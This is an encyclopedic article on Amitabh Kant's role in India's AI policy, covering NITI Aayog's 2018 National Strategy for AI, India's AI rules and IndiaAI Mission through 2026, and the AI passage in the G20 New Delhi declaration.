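# Amitabh Kant on India's AI strategy and the G20's position on AI

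## Amitabh Kant's offices and who makes AI policy in India

Amitabh Kant (born 1956) is a retired Indian civil servant who held two posts relevant to artificial intelligence. From 2016 to 2022 he was chief executive of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, which published the country's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in 2018. From 2022 to 2025 he was India's sherpa at the G20, the forum of nineteen large economies, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. A sherpa personally represents a leader and negotiates the text that G20 leaders adopt. Kant was sherpa when the leaders adopted the New Delhi declaration, which includes a passage on AI, on 9 September 2023. Since leaving government he has argued that countries should build and share AI as public infrastructure.

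Neither post gave Kant the power to make rules about AI. In India, Parliament holds that power, as do ministries and sector regulators under existing statutes. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is the most important of these ministries. Statements in the 2018 strategy, the G20 text and Kant's speeches therefore carry quite different weight, even when their wording is similar.

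### Kant's career, in and out of government

Kant joined the Indian Administrative Service, the country's senior civil service, in 1980. Before NITI Aayog, he worked mostly on promotion and industrial policy. HCLTech (2025), the technology company whose board he later joined, credits him with the "God's Own Country" tourism campaign for the state of Kerala and a leading role in the Startup India and Make in India programmes. He was chief executive of NITI Aayog from 17 February 2016 to 30 June 2022. He became India's G20 sherpa on 8 July 2022, a few months before the country's year-long G20 presidency began.

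He stayed on as sherpa after that presidency ended and resigned on 16 June 2025, so his statements about AI since then are those of a private citizen. Rediff's *Amitabh Kant resigns as G20 sherpa* (2025) quoted a LinkedIn post in which he thanked the prime minister for accepting the resignation and wrote that he wanted to "embrace new opportunities" after 45 years of government service. Some press reports from February 2026 still call him India's sherpa, as does an undated author page at The Week, an Indian news magazine. Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race* correctly calls him the former sherpa.

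Kant has also expressed his views on AI as a company director. On 27 June 2025, eleven days after resigning, he became a senior adviser to the Canadian investment firm Fairfax, according to The Tribune's *Amitabh Kant joins IndiGo as non-executive director*, and he joined IndiGo's board that September. Two other appointments are more closely related to AI. On 8 September 2025 he became an independent director of HCLTech, which sells AI, engineering and cloud computing services and had revenues of $14 billion in the year to June 2025. His term runs to 7 September 2030, according to The Tribune's *HCLTech appoints Amitabh Kant as Independent Director for 5 years* (2025), which cited the company's stock-exchange filing. In November 2025 he joined the board of upGrad, an online education and training company. Storyboard18's *UpGrad appoints former G20 Sherpa Amitabh Kant to board* noted that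 upGrad had invested in AI-driven learning systems and was preparing for a possible stock-market listing.

HCLTech gains when companies and governments adopt AI, and upGrad gains when workers decide they need to retrain, so Kant has had a business connection to what he recommends since the autumn of 2025. This connection is weak evidence about why he holds his views, because the 2018 strategy and the New Delhi declaration both favoured wide use of AI years before either company appointed him, but it is a reason to check the date of a given statement.

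### What each office could decide

The cabinet created NITI Aayog by resolution rather than by statute in January 2015 to replace the Planning Commission, and the prime minister chairs it. Its staff draft strategies, monitor programmes and advise ministries and state governments. They cannot issue binding rules, license products or fine companies, and no ministry has to fund the strategies they publish.

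The division of work was visible in September 2025, when NITI Aayog released a roadmap on AI and economic growth and the MeitY minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, stated the government's line on regulation at the launch. Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI* quoted him as saying that where regulation and innovation conflict, "we consciously tilt towards innovation". When NITI Aayog got a new chief executive in July 2026, Business Today's *Who is Anurag Jain?* (2026) listed infrastructure planning, manufacturing, logistics and relations between the central government and the states, but not AI regulation, as areas where observers expected it to coordinate more.

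A G20 sherpa, by contrast, works on the leader's instructions, proposing wording and trading concessions to produce a draft the leaders can sign. The G20 decides by consensus, so any member can block a sentence, and the declaration is not legally binding. Kant described the 2023 summit as having reached "100% consensus from all countries on all issues" and credited Prime Minister Narendra Modi, in a tribute on PMIndia's *Amitabh Kant, Sherpa G20, Former CEO of NitiAayog*. HCLTech gave Kant more of the credit when it announced him as a new director. Both have an interest in who gets the credit, but they agree that the declaration was adopted unanimously. Governments with very different domestic AI rules, including those of the United States, China and the European Union, therefore all found the AI passage acceptable. Because it needed everyone's agreement, the passage is poor evidence of what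 Kant, or even India, would have written alone.

MeitY is the "nodal", or lead, ministry for technology regulation, according to *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024). It administers the Information Technology Act of 2000, under which it can make binding rules for "intermediaries", the platforms and services that carry other people's content. For anything the Act does not cover, MeitY can draft a bill, which Parliament must then pass. MeitY is also responsible for the IndiaAI Mission, through which it funds the AI companies it would regulate. The Mission is the government's programme for computing power, datasets, models and applications, and it began in March 2024 with about $1.3 billion over five years.

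Other government bodies also have a role in AI policy. Abhishek Singh, head of the IndiaAI Mission, said in October 2025 that each sector's regulator would deal with harm caused by AI in that sector, and named the Indian Council of Medical Research for health care and the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, for finance (The Week, *To encourage innovation we chose to regulate only harm caused by AI*). Mohanty and Sahu interviewed seventeen officials, executives, lawyers and scholars on condition of anonymity. They identified a role for the Principal Scientific Adviser, whose office had the task of giving "strategic guidance" on AI regulation, and expected the Prime Minister's Office and the National Security Council Secretariat to be highly influential. They found disagreement inside the government, and one official involved in framing AI policy told them that MeitY was "not doing enough"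 about the risks.

### Digital public infrastructure: the example of a UPI payment

Kant's later proposals for AI draw on an Indian idea called digital public infrastructure (DPI). DPI consists of shared digital systems, such as those for identity and payments, on which public bodies and companies build services. The best-known example is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between bank accounts by phone.

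Suppose a customer buys tea from a stall. She opens a payment app, say PhonePe, scans the stallholder's printed code, which contains his UPI address, and enters the amount and her PIN. The app passes the request, through a partner bank, to a central switch run by the National Payments Corporation of India. The switch sends it to the customer's bank, which checks the PIN and debits her account. The switch then instructs the stallholder's bank to credit his. The customer and stallholder get a confirmation within seconds, and the banks settle what they owe one another later. The payment works the same way if the stallholder uses another bank and a rival app, such as Google Pay.

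The shared layer here consists of the switch, the system of addresses, the message formats and the rules for joining. It is public in the sense that any qualifying firm can connect on common terms and the Reserve Bank oversees it, although the corporation that runs the switch is a not-for-profit company owned by banks. Companies compete on top of this layer by designing apps, offering bank accounts, and selling loans or insurance to users. The main economic argument for the arrangement is that a newcomer does not have to build a payment network or persuade merchants across the country to sign up.

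Shared infrastructure does not guarantee even competition among the companies that use it. PhonePe and Google Pay have long handled most UPI payments between them, although the switch is open to their rivals on the same terms. UPI also does not show by itself that the same division between shared infrastructure and competing services would suit AI, where the costly parts are chips, data and trained models instead of a messaging standard.

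### India's AI rules from 2024 to 2026

In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI or regulating its growth. It appeared to reverse course on 1 March 2024, when MeitY issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to users in India. The ministry also suggested a pop-up warning users that the output could be wrong, according to *India's foray into regulating AI* (2024), published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It told companies to comply immediately and to take steps against algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video).

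An advisory is not a binding rule under Indian law, as IAPP pointed out, but MeitY tied this one to the "due diligence" that platforms must perform to keep their legal protection from liability for what users post, so ignoring it carried a risk. After sharp criticism, the ministry replaced the advisory within a fortnight. The new version, issued on 15 March, dropped both the permission requirement and a duty to send the government a status report, as Inc42's *IT ministry removes approval need for new AI models rollout* (2024) reported. It kept the call to label AI-generated content, according to LatestLY's *Govt removes permit requirement for untested AI models, calls for labelling content* (2024). One official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that the original advisory resulted from another agency's influence. This is a single anonymous account that suits MeitY, though it fits the divisions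 they found elsewhere.

In July 2025 MeitY set up a committee to draft a governance framework that would draw on existing laws, according to an explainer from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. Kant had left government the month before. On 5 November 2025 the ministry released the resulting India AI Governance Guidelines, which the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced as a framework for "safe, inclusive, and responsible AI adoption across sectors". The guidelines contain seven principles, along with recommendations in six areas, and rely on existing statutes such as the Information Technology Act and the data protection law of 2023.

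Mohanty, by then one of the guidelines' lead authors, contrasted them with the EU's AI Act and said that India's approach "favors self-regulation and voluntary measures". The journalist Krishnan (2025) also reported objections in *India charts its own course on AI regulation*. The cybersecurity lawyer Pawan Duggal pointed out that the guidelines are not legally binding, so nobody faces legal consequences for ignoring them. Urvashi Aneja, who directs the research firm Digital Futures Lab, found nothing in them on job losses or market concentration, and little on how India would achieve its stated aims, such as better access to public data.

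Duggal's point affects how to read the government's own description of the guidelines. In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025) stated that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". The same release called them "principle-based and not prescriptive" and said enforcement was left to sector regulators. Because the guidelines cannot stop a deployment themselves, both statements can be true only if a regulator uses its existing powers to do so. That month the government also told the upper house of Parliament that a single law across sectors was not needed at that stage.

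MeitY's amended rules for intermediaries, which took effect on 20 February 2026, cover "synthetically generated information", meaning AI-made or altered audio and images that look or sound real. The law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* describes the new duties as the country's first binding, AI-specific obligations and stresses that they apply only to intermediaries. Platforms must remove synthetic content within three hours once a court or competent authority flags it. The definition excludes routine editing and good-faith educational or design work.

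Pressure for something broader grew over the following months. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended that the government explore a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI, which the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) called a notable departure from the official position. In April MeitY announced an AI Governance and Economic Group, chaired by Vaishnaw, to coordinate policy across ministries, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Its tasks include finding gaps in regulation and judging whether laws need amending. Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that by the end of that month the group was planning to press for one legal framework covering AI companies, including developers of large language models.

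The ministry then changed course. Vaishnaw said in June that AI might need a new legal framework because the existing technology law long predated it. On 3 July MeitY's most senior civil servant, Secretary S. Krishnan, went further, saying that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation." He would not give a date, explaining that officials can prepare a draft but do not control when a bill appears (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). Six days later he said that consultations and drafting would begin, though the law's scope and its relation to existing statutes remained open, according to Nadkarni (2026) in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

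On 8 October Vaishnaw promised that within 30 days the government would release a consultation paper as the basis for regulation, covering safety and security, a "human-first" approach, retraining, inclusion and limiting harm. According to Aryan's *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026), he wanted a "techno-legal" method, in which technical tools work alongside legal duties and industry does much of the implementing. On 23 October he said outright that AI's risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) contrasted this with the December 2025 statement to Parliament and noted that he had not explained why the government changed its mind.

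The 30 days ran out in early November. On 6 December 2026, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the consultation paper was late, amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The voluntary guidelines of 2025 and the deepfake rules of February 2026 therefore remain the government's main texts on AI, and neither requires developers to ask permission before releasing a model.

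## The 2018 National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence

In March 2018, three months before the strategy appeared, Kant set out his own view of AI in his Business Standard newspaper column, *Embrace Artificial Intelligence on a war footing*. He attributed the technology's spread to parallel computing, better algorithms and the data that the internet had produced. He noted that error rates in labelling images had fallen from 28.5 per cent to 2.5 per cent since 2010, and cited an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI would contribute $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. The newspaper labelled these as personal views, but Kant was already in charge of the official work. In the February budget speech, the finance minister, Arun Jaitley, had told the think tank NITI Aayog to set up a national AI programme. According to the technology news site FactorDaily, NITI Aayog had started work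 on AI about a year before the strategy came out, at a meeting that Kant chaired.

NITI Aayog published the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* as a discussion paper on 4 June 2018. Kant signed the introduction, in which he called the paper an "essential pre-read" and said it left out costs and details of execution until consultations had taken place. Anna Roy, the adviser who led the work, signed the acknowledgments and credited four colleagues with contributions to the writing (Arnab Kumar, Punit Shukla, Aalekh Sharan and Tanay Mahindru). The introduction is therefore the best guide to what Kant himself endorsed. Roy also thanked Nvidia, Intel, IBM and McKinsey, among others, and noted a "special contribution" by the consultancy Accenture. Several of these firms stood to gain from the recommendations. Accenture supplied the paper's growth forecast, and NITI Aayog credited Nvidia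 for a boxed proposal to build a national AI computer, which would need the kind of chips Nvidia sells.

### The argument for state leadership, applied to farming

NITI Aayog reasoned that companies adopt AI where it raises their revenue or cuts their costs, so banks and carmakers had moved first. In other fields, much of the benefit goes to people who never pay the company, which economists call an externality, so firms invest less than would be best for society. Kant wrote that India should aim for "optimisation of social goods, rather than maximisation of topline growth". NITI Aayog chose five sectors in which the state should lead: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport.

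Kant next argued that India could benefit from a "late-movers' advantage". He conceded that India was some way from producing pioneering AI of its own, and proposed that it adapt what others had invented while it built up research capacity. (He has argued since leaving government that first movers do not necessarily win.) Elsewhere in the paper, NITI Aayog warned that countries that waited a few years to form a strategy would probably not catch up. The two positions are compatible if India can catch up after a late start in inventing AI, but not after a late start in training people and collecting data. Finally, Kant argued that whatever worked in India could serve "40% or more of the world", because other developing countries have similar problems.

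Agriculture employed 49 per cent of India's workforce but produced only 16 per cent of its GDP. McKinsey had ranked it in the bottom third of 19 sectors for the potential value of AI, and NITI Aayog suggested this might be why private firms had stayed away. Better advice on when to sow can matter a great deal to a smallholder's family, but the smallholder can pay very little for it.

The second step was an existing pilot. Microsoft and ICRISAT, an international crop research institute, analysed thirty years of climate data, estimated when the soil would hold enough moisture, and sent farmers text messages on when and how deep to sow and what fertiliser to apply. Farmers needed only a basic phone. FactorDaily reported that the pilot began with 175 farmers in Andhra Pradesh in June 2016 and grew to more than 3,000 in two states the next year, when yields rose by 10 to 30 per cent, depending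 on the crop. The third step would be to adapt the same service to other countries' climates.

Neither NITI Aayog nor FactorDaily reported how farmers who did not get the messages fared in the same seasons, so good weather may explain part of the gain in yields. The pilot also did not settle who would pay for a national service. *Welcome AI!*, a response from the Indian digital-rights group SFLC.in, objected that monitoring soil and crops with AI would require substantial investment by both government and farms, as well as training for farmers. Text messages avoid much of the cost to farmers, but the objection holds for the more elaborate tools in NITI Aayog's paper. SFLC.in thought AI tutoring was equally impractical for public schools that lacked basic computing equipment.

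The export argument drew a different complaint. NITI Aayog had described India as a "playground" where companies from around the world could develop products for poorer countries. Abraham, Hickok and colleagues welcomed the strategy overall in *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, the Centre for Internet and Society's response. But they cautioned against using India as an unregulated testing ground and wanted informed consent before anyone tried out high-risk technology there, according to a summary of the same title on Sunil Abraham's website. The concern is weak for sowing advice, which a farmer can ignore, but much stronger for the tuberculosis diagnosis tool that NITI Aayog gave as an example of an export.

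### Research centres, a data market and a "CERN for AI"

NITI Aayog identified five barriers:

- a shortage of expertise in AI research and its application
- poor access to usable data
- high costs and low awareness among potential users
- weak privacy and security, including a lack of formal rules on making data anonymous
- too little collaboration

The strategy cited a survey that found that only 386 of the world's 22,000 PhD-educated AI researchers were in India. Conversations held for the strategy suggested that fewer than 50 people in the country did serious AI research.

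The paper's remedy was two tiers of research centres. Centres of Research Excellence (COREs), based at leading universities, would do basic research, such as how to train accurate models from small data sets. International Centres for Transformational AI (ICTAIs), run jointly with companies, would turn that research into products for the five sectors. Despite Kant's remark about leaving out finances, the paper suggested Rs 0.5 billion to Rs 1 billion for each CORE. Each ICTAI would get Rs 2 billion to Rs 5 billion for its first five years, partly from private partners. Both types of centre would use a shared cloud computer called AIRAWAT.

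The National AI Marketplace was meant to deal with the shortage of data. A hospital group with thousands of chest scans, for example, would offer access to them on a data market. Workers hired through a second market would label the signs of disease, and a start-up would train a model on the labelled scans and sell its use to other hospitals through a third. NITI Aayog preferred a decentralised design based on blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, because it expected data owners to refuse to give their data to a central host. It also wanted an audit trail to discourage buyers from reselling data, but the trail would cover only sales made on the market, and a buyer could still copy a file and sell it elsewhere. SFLC.in counted the marketplace among the paper's most innovative ideas but wanted a strong data protection law, with penalties, in place first.

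In the paper, NITI Aayog took the idea of a "CERN for AI" from the psychologist Gary Marcus. CERN is the European physics laboratory whose member states share the cost of machines that few could afford alone. NITI Aayog wanted India to bring governments, companies and researchers together in a similar body spread across many countries. The body would work on problems such as general AI, explainability and the protection of personal data. NITI Aayog left its funding and mandate to later talks.

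NITI Aayog also considered Indian patent law too narrow for AI and suggested a task force to change it. SFLC.in replied that the Patents Act rightly excludes algorithms and computer programs as such, because large companies would be the first to file claims and small developers would struggle to work around them.

### The ethics chapter and the 2021 principles

NITI Aayog opened the ethics chapter, which begins on page 85, by pointing out that human officials and judges are biased too and that algorithms might do better, but it still wanted "much higher standards" for AI. Its fairness proposals were modest. Developers should look for bias in a given use, assess its effect and find ways to reduce it, an approach NITI Aayog called "reactive". On explainability, it argued that publishing code would help few users and that people needed to know how a system reached its decision. It added that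 too much disclosure could let people game the system, and called for more research.

The proposals on liability were more specific, and they favoured developers. If a hospital's diagnostic software missed a tumour, strict liability would require the patient to show only that the software was defective and harmed her. Under the negligence test that NITI Aayog preferred, she would also have to show that the developer had been careless. "Safe harbours" would limit developers' liability if they had taken appropriate steps to design, test and monitor the product. Each party would owe only its own share of the damages, so if a court held the hospital 70 per cent responsible and the hospital was bankrupt, the patient would lose 70 per cent of her compensation. The proposals would also bar lawsuits over harm that had not yet happened.

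These rules would make selling AI less risky, which suits a strategy for spreading its use. They would also require the patient to prove carelessness in a system that NITI Aayog had called a "black box" a few pages earlier. SFLC.in doubted that self-regulation and safe harbours would work in cases of gross negligence or with new technologies. The chapter cited airline safety as a model because investigators look for the part that failed and prevent a repeat, but it proposed no body to investigate AI accidents.

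On privacy, NITI Aayog backed the data protection law that a committee under Justice B. N. Srikrishna was then drafting. It also recommended international standards, self-regulation, research into privacy-preserving techniques, and separate rules for individual sectors, citing Germany's framework for self-driving cars. Roy was less cautious when he told FactorDaily that "we don't want privacy to be over hyped" to the point where data could not serve the greater good.

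The two privacy concerns that the chapter discussed at length were how companies use personal data and whether large data sets give them an unfair advantage. The chapter played down the second, although the marketplace chapter had complained of an "oligopoly" built on access to data. The Centre for Internet and Society wanted anti-monopoly provisions against data hoarding. The state received less scrutiny. SFLC.in pointed out that the smart cities chapter recommended systems to predict crowd behaviour and monitor social media, and that the paper did not address military AI or transparency in the government's own use of AI.

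NITI Aayog did not consider the risks of highly capable AI in any detail. On an introductory page, it defined general AI and superintelligence and reported that most experts thought general AI was "a long way off". After that, it mentioned general AI mainly as a research topic for the COREs and the "CERN for AI". It recommended the charter of OpenAI, the American AI company, as a model for ethics councils at the research centres. That charter is largely about developing general AI safely, but the ethics chapter did not cover loss of control over such systems or their deliberate misuse.

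In 2021 NITI Aayog followed the strategy with principles for responsible AI. The consultancy EY lists them as safety, equality, inclusivity, privacy, transparency, accountability and the reinforcement of positive human values. The 2018 ethics chapter had no separate sections on safety or inclusivity.

### The forecast of $957 billion by 2035

The best-known number linked to the strategy came from a study that Accenture made with the economics consultancy Frontier Economics and released in December 2017. The study compared India's expected growth with and without AI. It estimated that AI could raise annual growth by 1.3 percentage points and add $957 billion, or 15 per cent, to the size of the economy in 2035, according to the press release in TelecomTV's *Artificial intelligence could add $957 billion to Indian economy* (2017). Accenture expected the 2035 economy to reach $6.4 trillion without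 AI and about $7.36 trillion with it, as The Asian Age reported in *AI could help add USD 957 billion to Indian economy*.

An extra 1.3 percentage points of growth every year from 2018 to 2035 would make the economy about a quarter larger, so Accenture's forecast of a 15 per cent gain implies that the boost builds up slowly. NITI Aayog quoted the 1.3 points in the strategy. In 2019 Kant repeated that figure and the $957 billion in a letter to central and state ministries, which the magazine Swarajya reported under the headline *AI can potentially add 1.3 per cent to GDP by 2035*. The headline confused the growth rate with the size of the economy. A one-off gain of 1.3 per cent would be less than a tenth of the gain Accenture forecast.

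Accenture, which sells AI services, made its forecast conditional on the "right investments", as Business Standard reported in *AI could help add $957 bn to Indian economy*. India's spending has remained small compared with that of the United States, the leader, according to Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026). NITI Aayog has since used a larger figure. Its *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025), a report on how to raise India's growth to 8 per cent a year, led to headlines such as Entrepreneur India's *AI Could Add up to USD 1.7 Trillion to India's Economy* (2025). The new figure is part of a plan for faster growth and does not mean that AI has outperformed Accenture's forecast.

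### The dispute with MeitY over money and control

Kant said in 2018 that a task force would speed up implementation, according to SFLC.in's entry *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, but NITI Aayog and MeitY spent much of the next two years disagreeing about who should run the programme. *Finance ministry clears NITI Aayog's artificial intelligence proposal* (Roychoudhury and Alawadhi, September 2019) described a "long-standing tiff" that had delayed a planned national AI centre. The finance ministry's expenditure committee had just cleared Rs 70 billion for NITI Aayog's plan through 2024–25. MeitY had said it could do the job for under Rs 5 billion, according to Electronics For You, and the committee had asked both bodies to explain the difference.

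Much of that difference came from the research centres. NITI Aayog wanted five COREs and twenty ICTAIs, which at the strategy's rates would cost between Rs 42.5 billion and Rs 105 billion, including the private share. One of its officials told reporters that AI "cannot be a monopoly of one ministry", as Entrackr reported. The government then formed a committee to settle the matter, according to Hunt (2019) in *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles*. The principal scientific adviser, K. VijayRaghavan, chaired it, and its members included the heads of NITI Aayog (then Kant) and MeitY. Another NITI Aayog official denied any tension.

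Eighteen months after the strategy came out, the government told Parliament that the details of its implementation were still "being finalised" (Ministry of Planning, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). In 2020 MeitY won responsibility for implementing the AI mission, with NITI Aayog helping in planning (Communications Today, *MeitY to implement AI mission, while Niti Aayog will help in planning*). The episode supports the AI Now Institute's *Analyzing India's AI Industrial Policy*, which describes India's approach as "more reactive than strategic" and fragmented between agencies. *AI for All*, a later publication from NeGD, the government's digital services division, credits the strategy with laying "the foundation of India's AI governance", which looks generous given this history.

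### What the IndiaAI Mission has built

India did not get a programme on the scale NITI Aayog had wanted until MeitY's IndiaAI Mission in 2024, nearly two years after Kant left the think tank. The mission has a budget of Rs 103.7 billion, and its largest achievement so far is in computing. By August 2026 it had made more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, available to Indian start-ups and researchers at about Rs 65 an hour, according to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026). The 2018 proposal for a shared computer also led to a result on a smaller scale when C-DAC, a research body under MeitY, installed AIRAWAT in Pune in 2023.

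Sahdev objected that computing took more than 40 per cent of the mission's budget. He argued that chips get cheaper without public help, while data in India's many languages has to be deliberately collected. His point recalls the second barrier in the 2018 strategy, but it is less persuasive for start-ups that cannot wait for chip prices to fall.

By August the government had granted 237 projects a total of 9.3 million GPU hours, according to its own figures, which ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is about ten days' work for 38,000 chips. The count may leave out the largest grants to model developers, or much of the capacity may be going to other customers. In October, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that the companies supplying the chips would probably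 look for customers abroad.

The mission has gone further than the 2018 strategy in one respect, by funding India's own foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build applications. It has chosen 20 proposals. In July, the MeitY minister told Parliament that they include models from the start-up Sarvam AI with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) and a speech model from Gnani.AI (ANI, *IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). More models followed in November (IANS, *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models*, 2026; IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). The government may also ask defence and aerospace organisations to prefer Indian models and avoid the most advanced foreign ones, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic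 AI models* (2026). That would be a major departure from the 2018 strategy's plan for India, as a late mover, to adapt other countries' technology.

Results in the five sectors are harder to find. ANI's August report listed 62 prototypes, 20 AI solutions in use and 58 approved centres of excellence, which have a similar purpose to the ICTAIs. The mission's data platform, AIKosh, is a library of data sets and models, and India has neither the blockchain market nor the "CERN for AI" that NITI Aayog proposed. The official totals count approvals and launches, so they do not measure whether farmers, patients or pupils are better off. Kant set that test in 2018, when he put social goods ahead of growth.

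## The G20's 2023 text on AI and Kant's argument about regulation

Kant made his main argument about regulating AI in a speech in Goa on 12 June 2023, three months before the G20 leaders met in New Delhi. He was addressing SAI20, a G20 group for national audit offices. India's Comptroller and Auditor General, who chaired it that year, had picked responsible AI as one of its two themes.

Kant said, "Technology will always be ahead of government," and argued that the more governments regulate, the more they risk stopping innovation. He concluded that G20 countries should leave entrepreneurs free to innovate within a "principle-based ethical framework". He also said governments would need early warning of new risks to reduce them effectively. The first two claims come from Infinity Compliance's *Need pro-innovation regulations for AI*, a reposted news report. The news-agency account in Business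 Standard's *AI offers new opportunities, also brings threats to privacy* (2023) omits them but reports the same conclusion.

Kant named four risks: new forms of discrimination and bias, threats to privacy and data protection, fake news, and dangers to people's safety online. All four were familiar from social media and older software. He does not mention job losses or a loss of control over advanced systems in either report.

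The Indian government had not settled its own view on regulating AI at the time. *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Mehra, 2023) reports that the government ruled out regulation in April 2023 but was talking about "risk-based, no-harm" regulation within months. Kant's speech was closer to the April position.

### The AI passage in the New Delhi declaration

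The G20's New Delhi declaration (2023) ends its part on technology and digital public infrastructure with a passage on AI. The passage has four sentences followed by three commitments.

The leaders opened by writing that AI "promises prosperity and expansion of the global digital economy". They said they aimed to use AI for the public good in a responsible, inclusive and "human-centric" way while protecting people's rights and safety.

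The next sentence sets out the safeguards, listing eleven matters that "must be addressed". Safety, fairness, biases, and "transparency and explainability" (whether people can see and understand how AI works) concern the systems themselves. Human rights, privacy and data protection concern the people AI affects. Ethics, accountability, regulation and human oversight concern how people keep AI in check. The leaders did not say who must address these matters, and they set no standard for any of them. Because the list includes regulation, a government that wants binding rules can cite this sentence as easily as one that does not.

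In the last sentence before the commitments, the leaders promised to work together on international cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI". They then committed themselves to:

- reaffirm the G20 AI Principles of 2019 and try to share information on using AI in the digital economy
- pursue a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" that maximises AI's benefits and takes its risks into account
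- promote responsible AI for achieving the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030

G20 leaders had endorsed the 2019 principles, which are not binding, at their summit in Osaka. *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) lists five: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Four of the eleven safeguards in the New Delhi text repeat words from these headings, so members had already accepted much of the passage's language. India had been less cooperative on other digital questions in 2019. Stal writes in *AI and the G20* that India boycotted the Osaka Track, a framework for talks on digital trade, partly out of concern for digital sovereignty.

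The second commitment rules out very little. One member could make companies test recruitment software for bias before they sell it, while another only published voluntary advice. The first could say that testing builds the trust new products need, and the second could say that its advice takes the risks into account. The phrase "regulatory/governance" also allows a government to meet the commitment through governance without regulation. This vagueness probably made it easier for members with very different domestic rules to agree.

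### The origin of the "pro-innovation" wording

In Goa, Kant had called for a "pro-innovation approach" that maximises the value of AI. The leaders' text in September closely resembles his wording, but refers to maximising "the benefits". Kant did not coin the phrase "pro-innovation approach". The British government had used it in the title of a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, and Mehra used it that April to describe the Indian government's position.

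The British plan was more specific than either Kant's speech or the G20 text. Existing regulators would apply principles in their own fields, and the government would not at first write them into law. The technology lawyer Rahul Matthan described the plan in his column *Pro Innovation Regulation* and urged India to copy it. Kant also wanted principles, but it is unclear from reports of his speech who would apply them. The G20 leaders left that decision to each member.

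The AI passage could have come from either the digital economy ministers or the sherpas, who negotiated the leaders' declaration as a whole. The ministers met in Bengaluru in August 2023, with MeitY in the chair, and had three priorities for the year: digital public infrastructure, security in the digital economy, and digital skills. The leaders' declaration welcomes by name their framework for digital public infrastructure and their security principles for businesses. The AI passage, however, refers only to the principles of 2019 and to no new document from 2023, which suggests that the sherpas wrote most of it. A year later, AI had become a theme of the digital ministers' own text, the G20 ministerial declaration (2024) from Maceió in Brazil.

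Even if the sherpas settled the wording, Kant may not have written it. The G20 does not publish its drafts, and any delegation could have proposed the phrase. Stal credits Modi with the push on AI. In an October 2023 column for the newspaper Mint, Kant and Amit Kapoor of the Institute for Competitiveness, an Indian research organisation, described the declaration as the work of many ministries, member countries and outside experts over hundreds of meetings, with India as an "honest broker". They mentioned AI once, in a list of achievements, and did not discuss the commitment on regulation. The similarity between Kant's argument in June and the G20's text in September is good evidence that he agreed with the text, but only weak evidence that he wrote it.

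### What the 100 per cent compliance score measured

The G20 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, checks whether members keep the promises they make at summits. It gave the New Delhi promise on AI a score of 100 per cent for the period from 11 September 2023 to 10 October 2024. The analysts scored only the sentence in which leaders promised to promote cooperation and further discussions on governance. They did not score the commitment on regulation, so the score does not show that every member adopted a pro-innovation approach.

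Under Raina and Batra's rules, a member scored +1 if it had acted to promote both cooperation and discussions on governance, 0 if it had promoted only cooperation, and −1 if it had done neither. The action did not have to be new, and a verbal reaffirmation could count. A step on international governance also counted as cooperation, so a single step could earn +1. All nineteen countries and the European Union scored +1.

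Besides repeating the promise, Argentina helped organise a seminar on web accessibility and AI in September 2023 with the telecommunications commission of the Organization of American States. In October it held a regional conference on AI and "digital sovereignty", which looked at possible rules for South America. In May 2024 it joined a group of countries that support voluntary principles and a code of conduct for AI systems, and took part in adopting the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. The analysts also listed a resolution on AI and sustainable development that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in March 2024.

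That last entry shows how little the study required of members. Every country in the General Assembly, including those outside the G20, could claim the same resolution as a contribution to cooperation. The spread of generative AI had also made the subject hard for any government to avoid, and the study didn't estimate what members would have done without the New Delhi declaration. The score supports the claim that G20 members kept talking about AI. A study of the pro-innovation commitment would have to define "pro-innovation" narrowly enough that a member could fail to meet it, and then compare the rules members adopted at home.

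### Matthan's praise and the case for binding rules

Matthan welcomed the passage soon after the summit. In *New Delhi Declaration*, he argued that other international forums had concentrated on AI's risks and harms, while the G20 had highlighted its benefits. He saw the same optimism in the declaration's other references to AI, such as those on education. His reading fits the passage's opening sentence and its commitment on regulation better than its list of eleven safeguards, which he did not discuss. He had also recommended that India adopt the British approach, so the G20 was endorsing a policy he already favoured.

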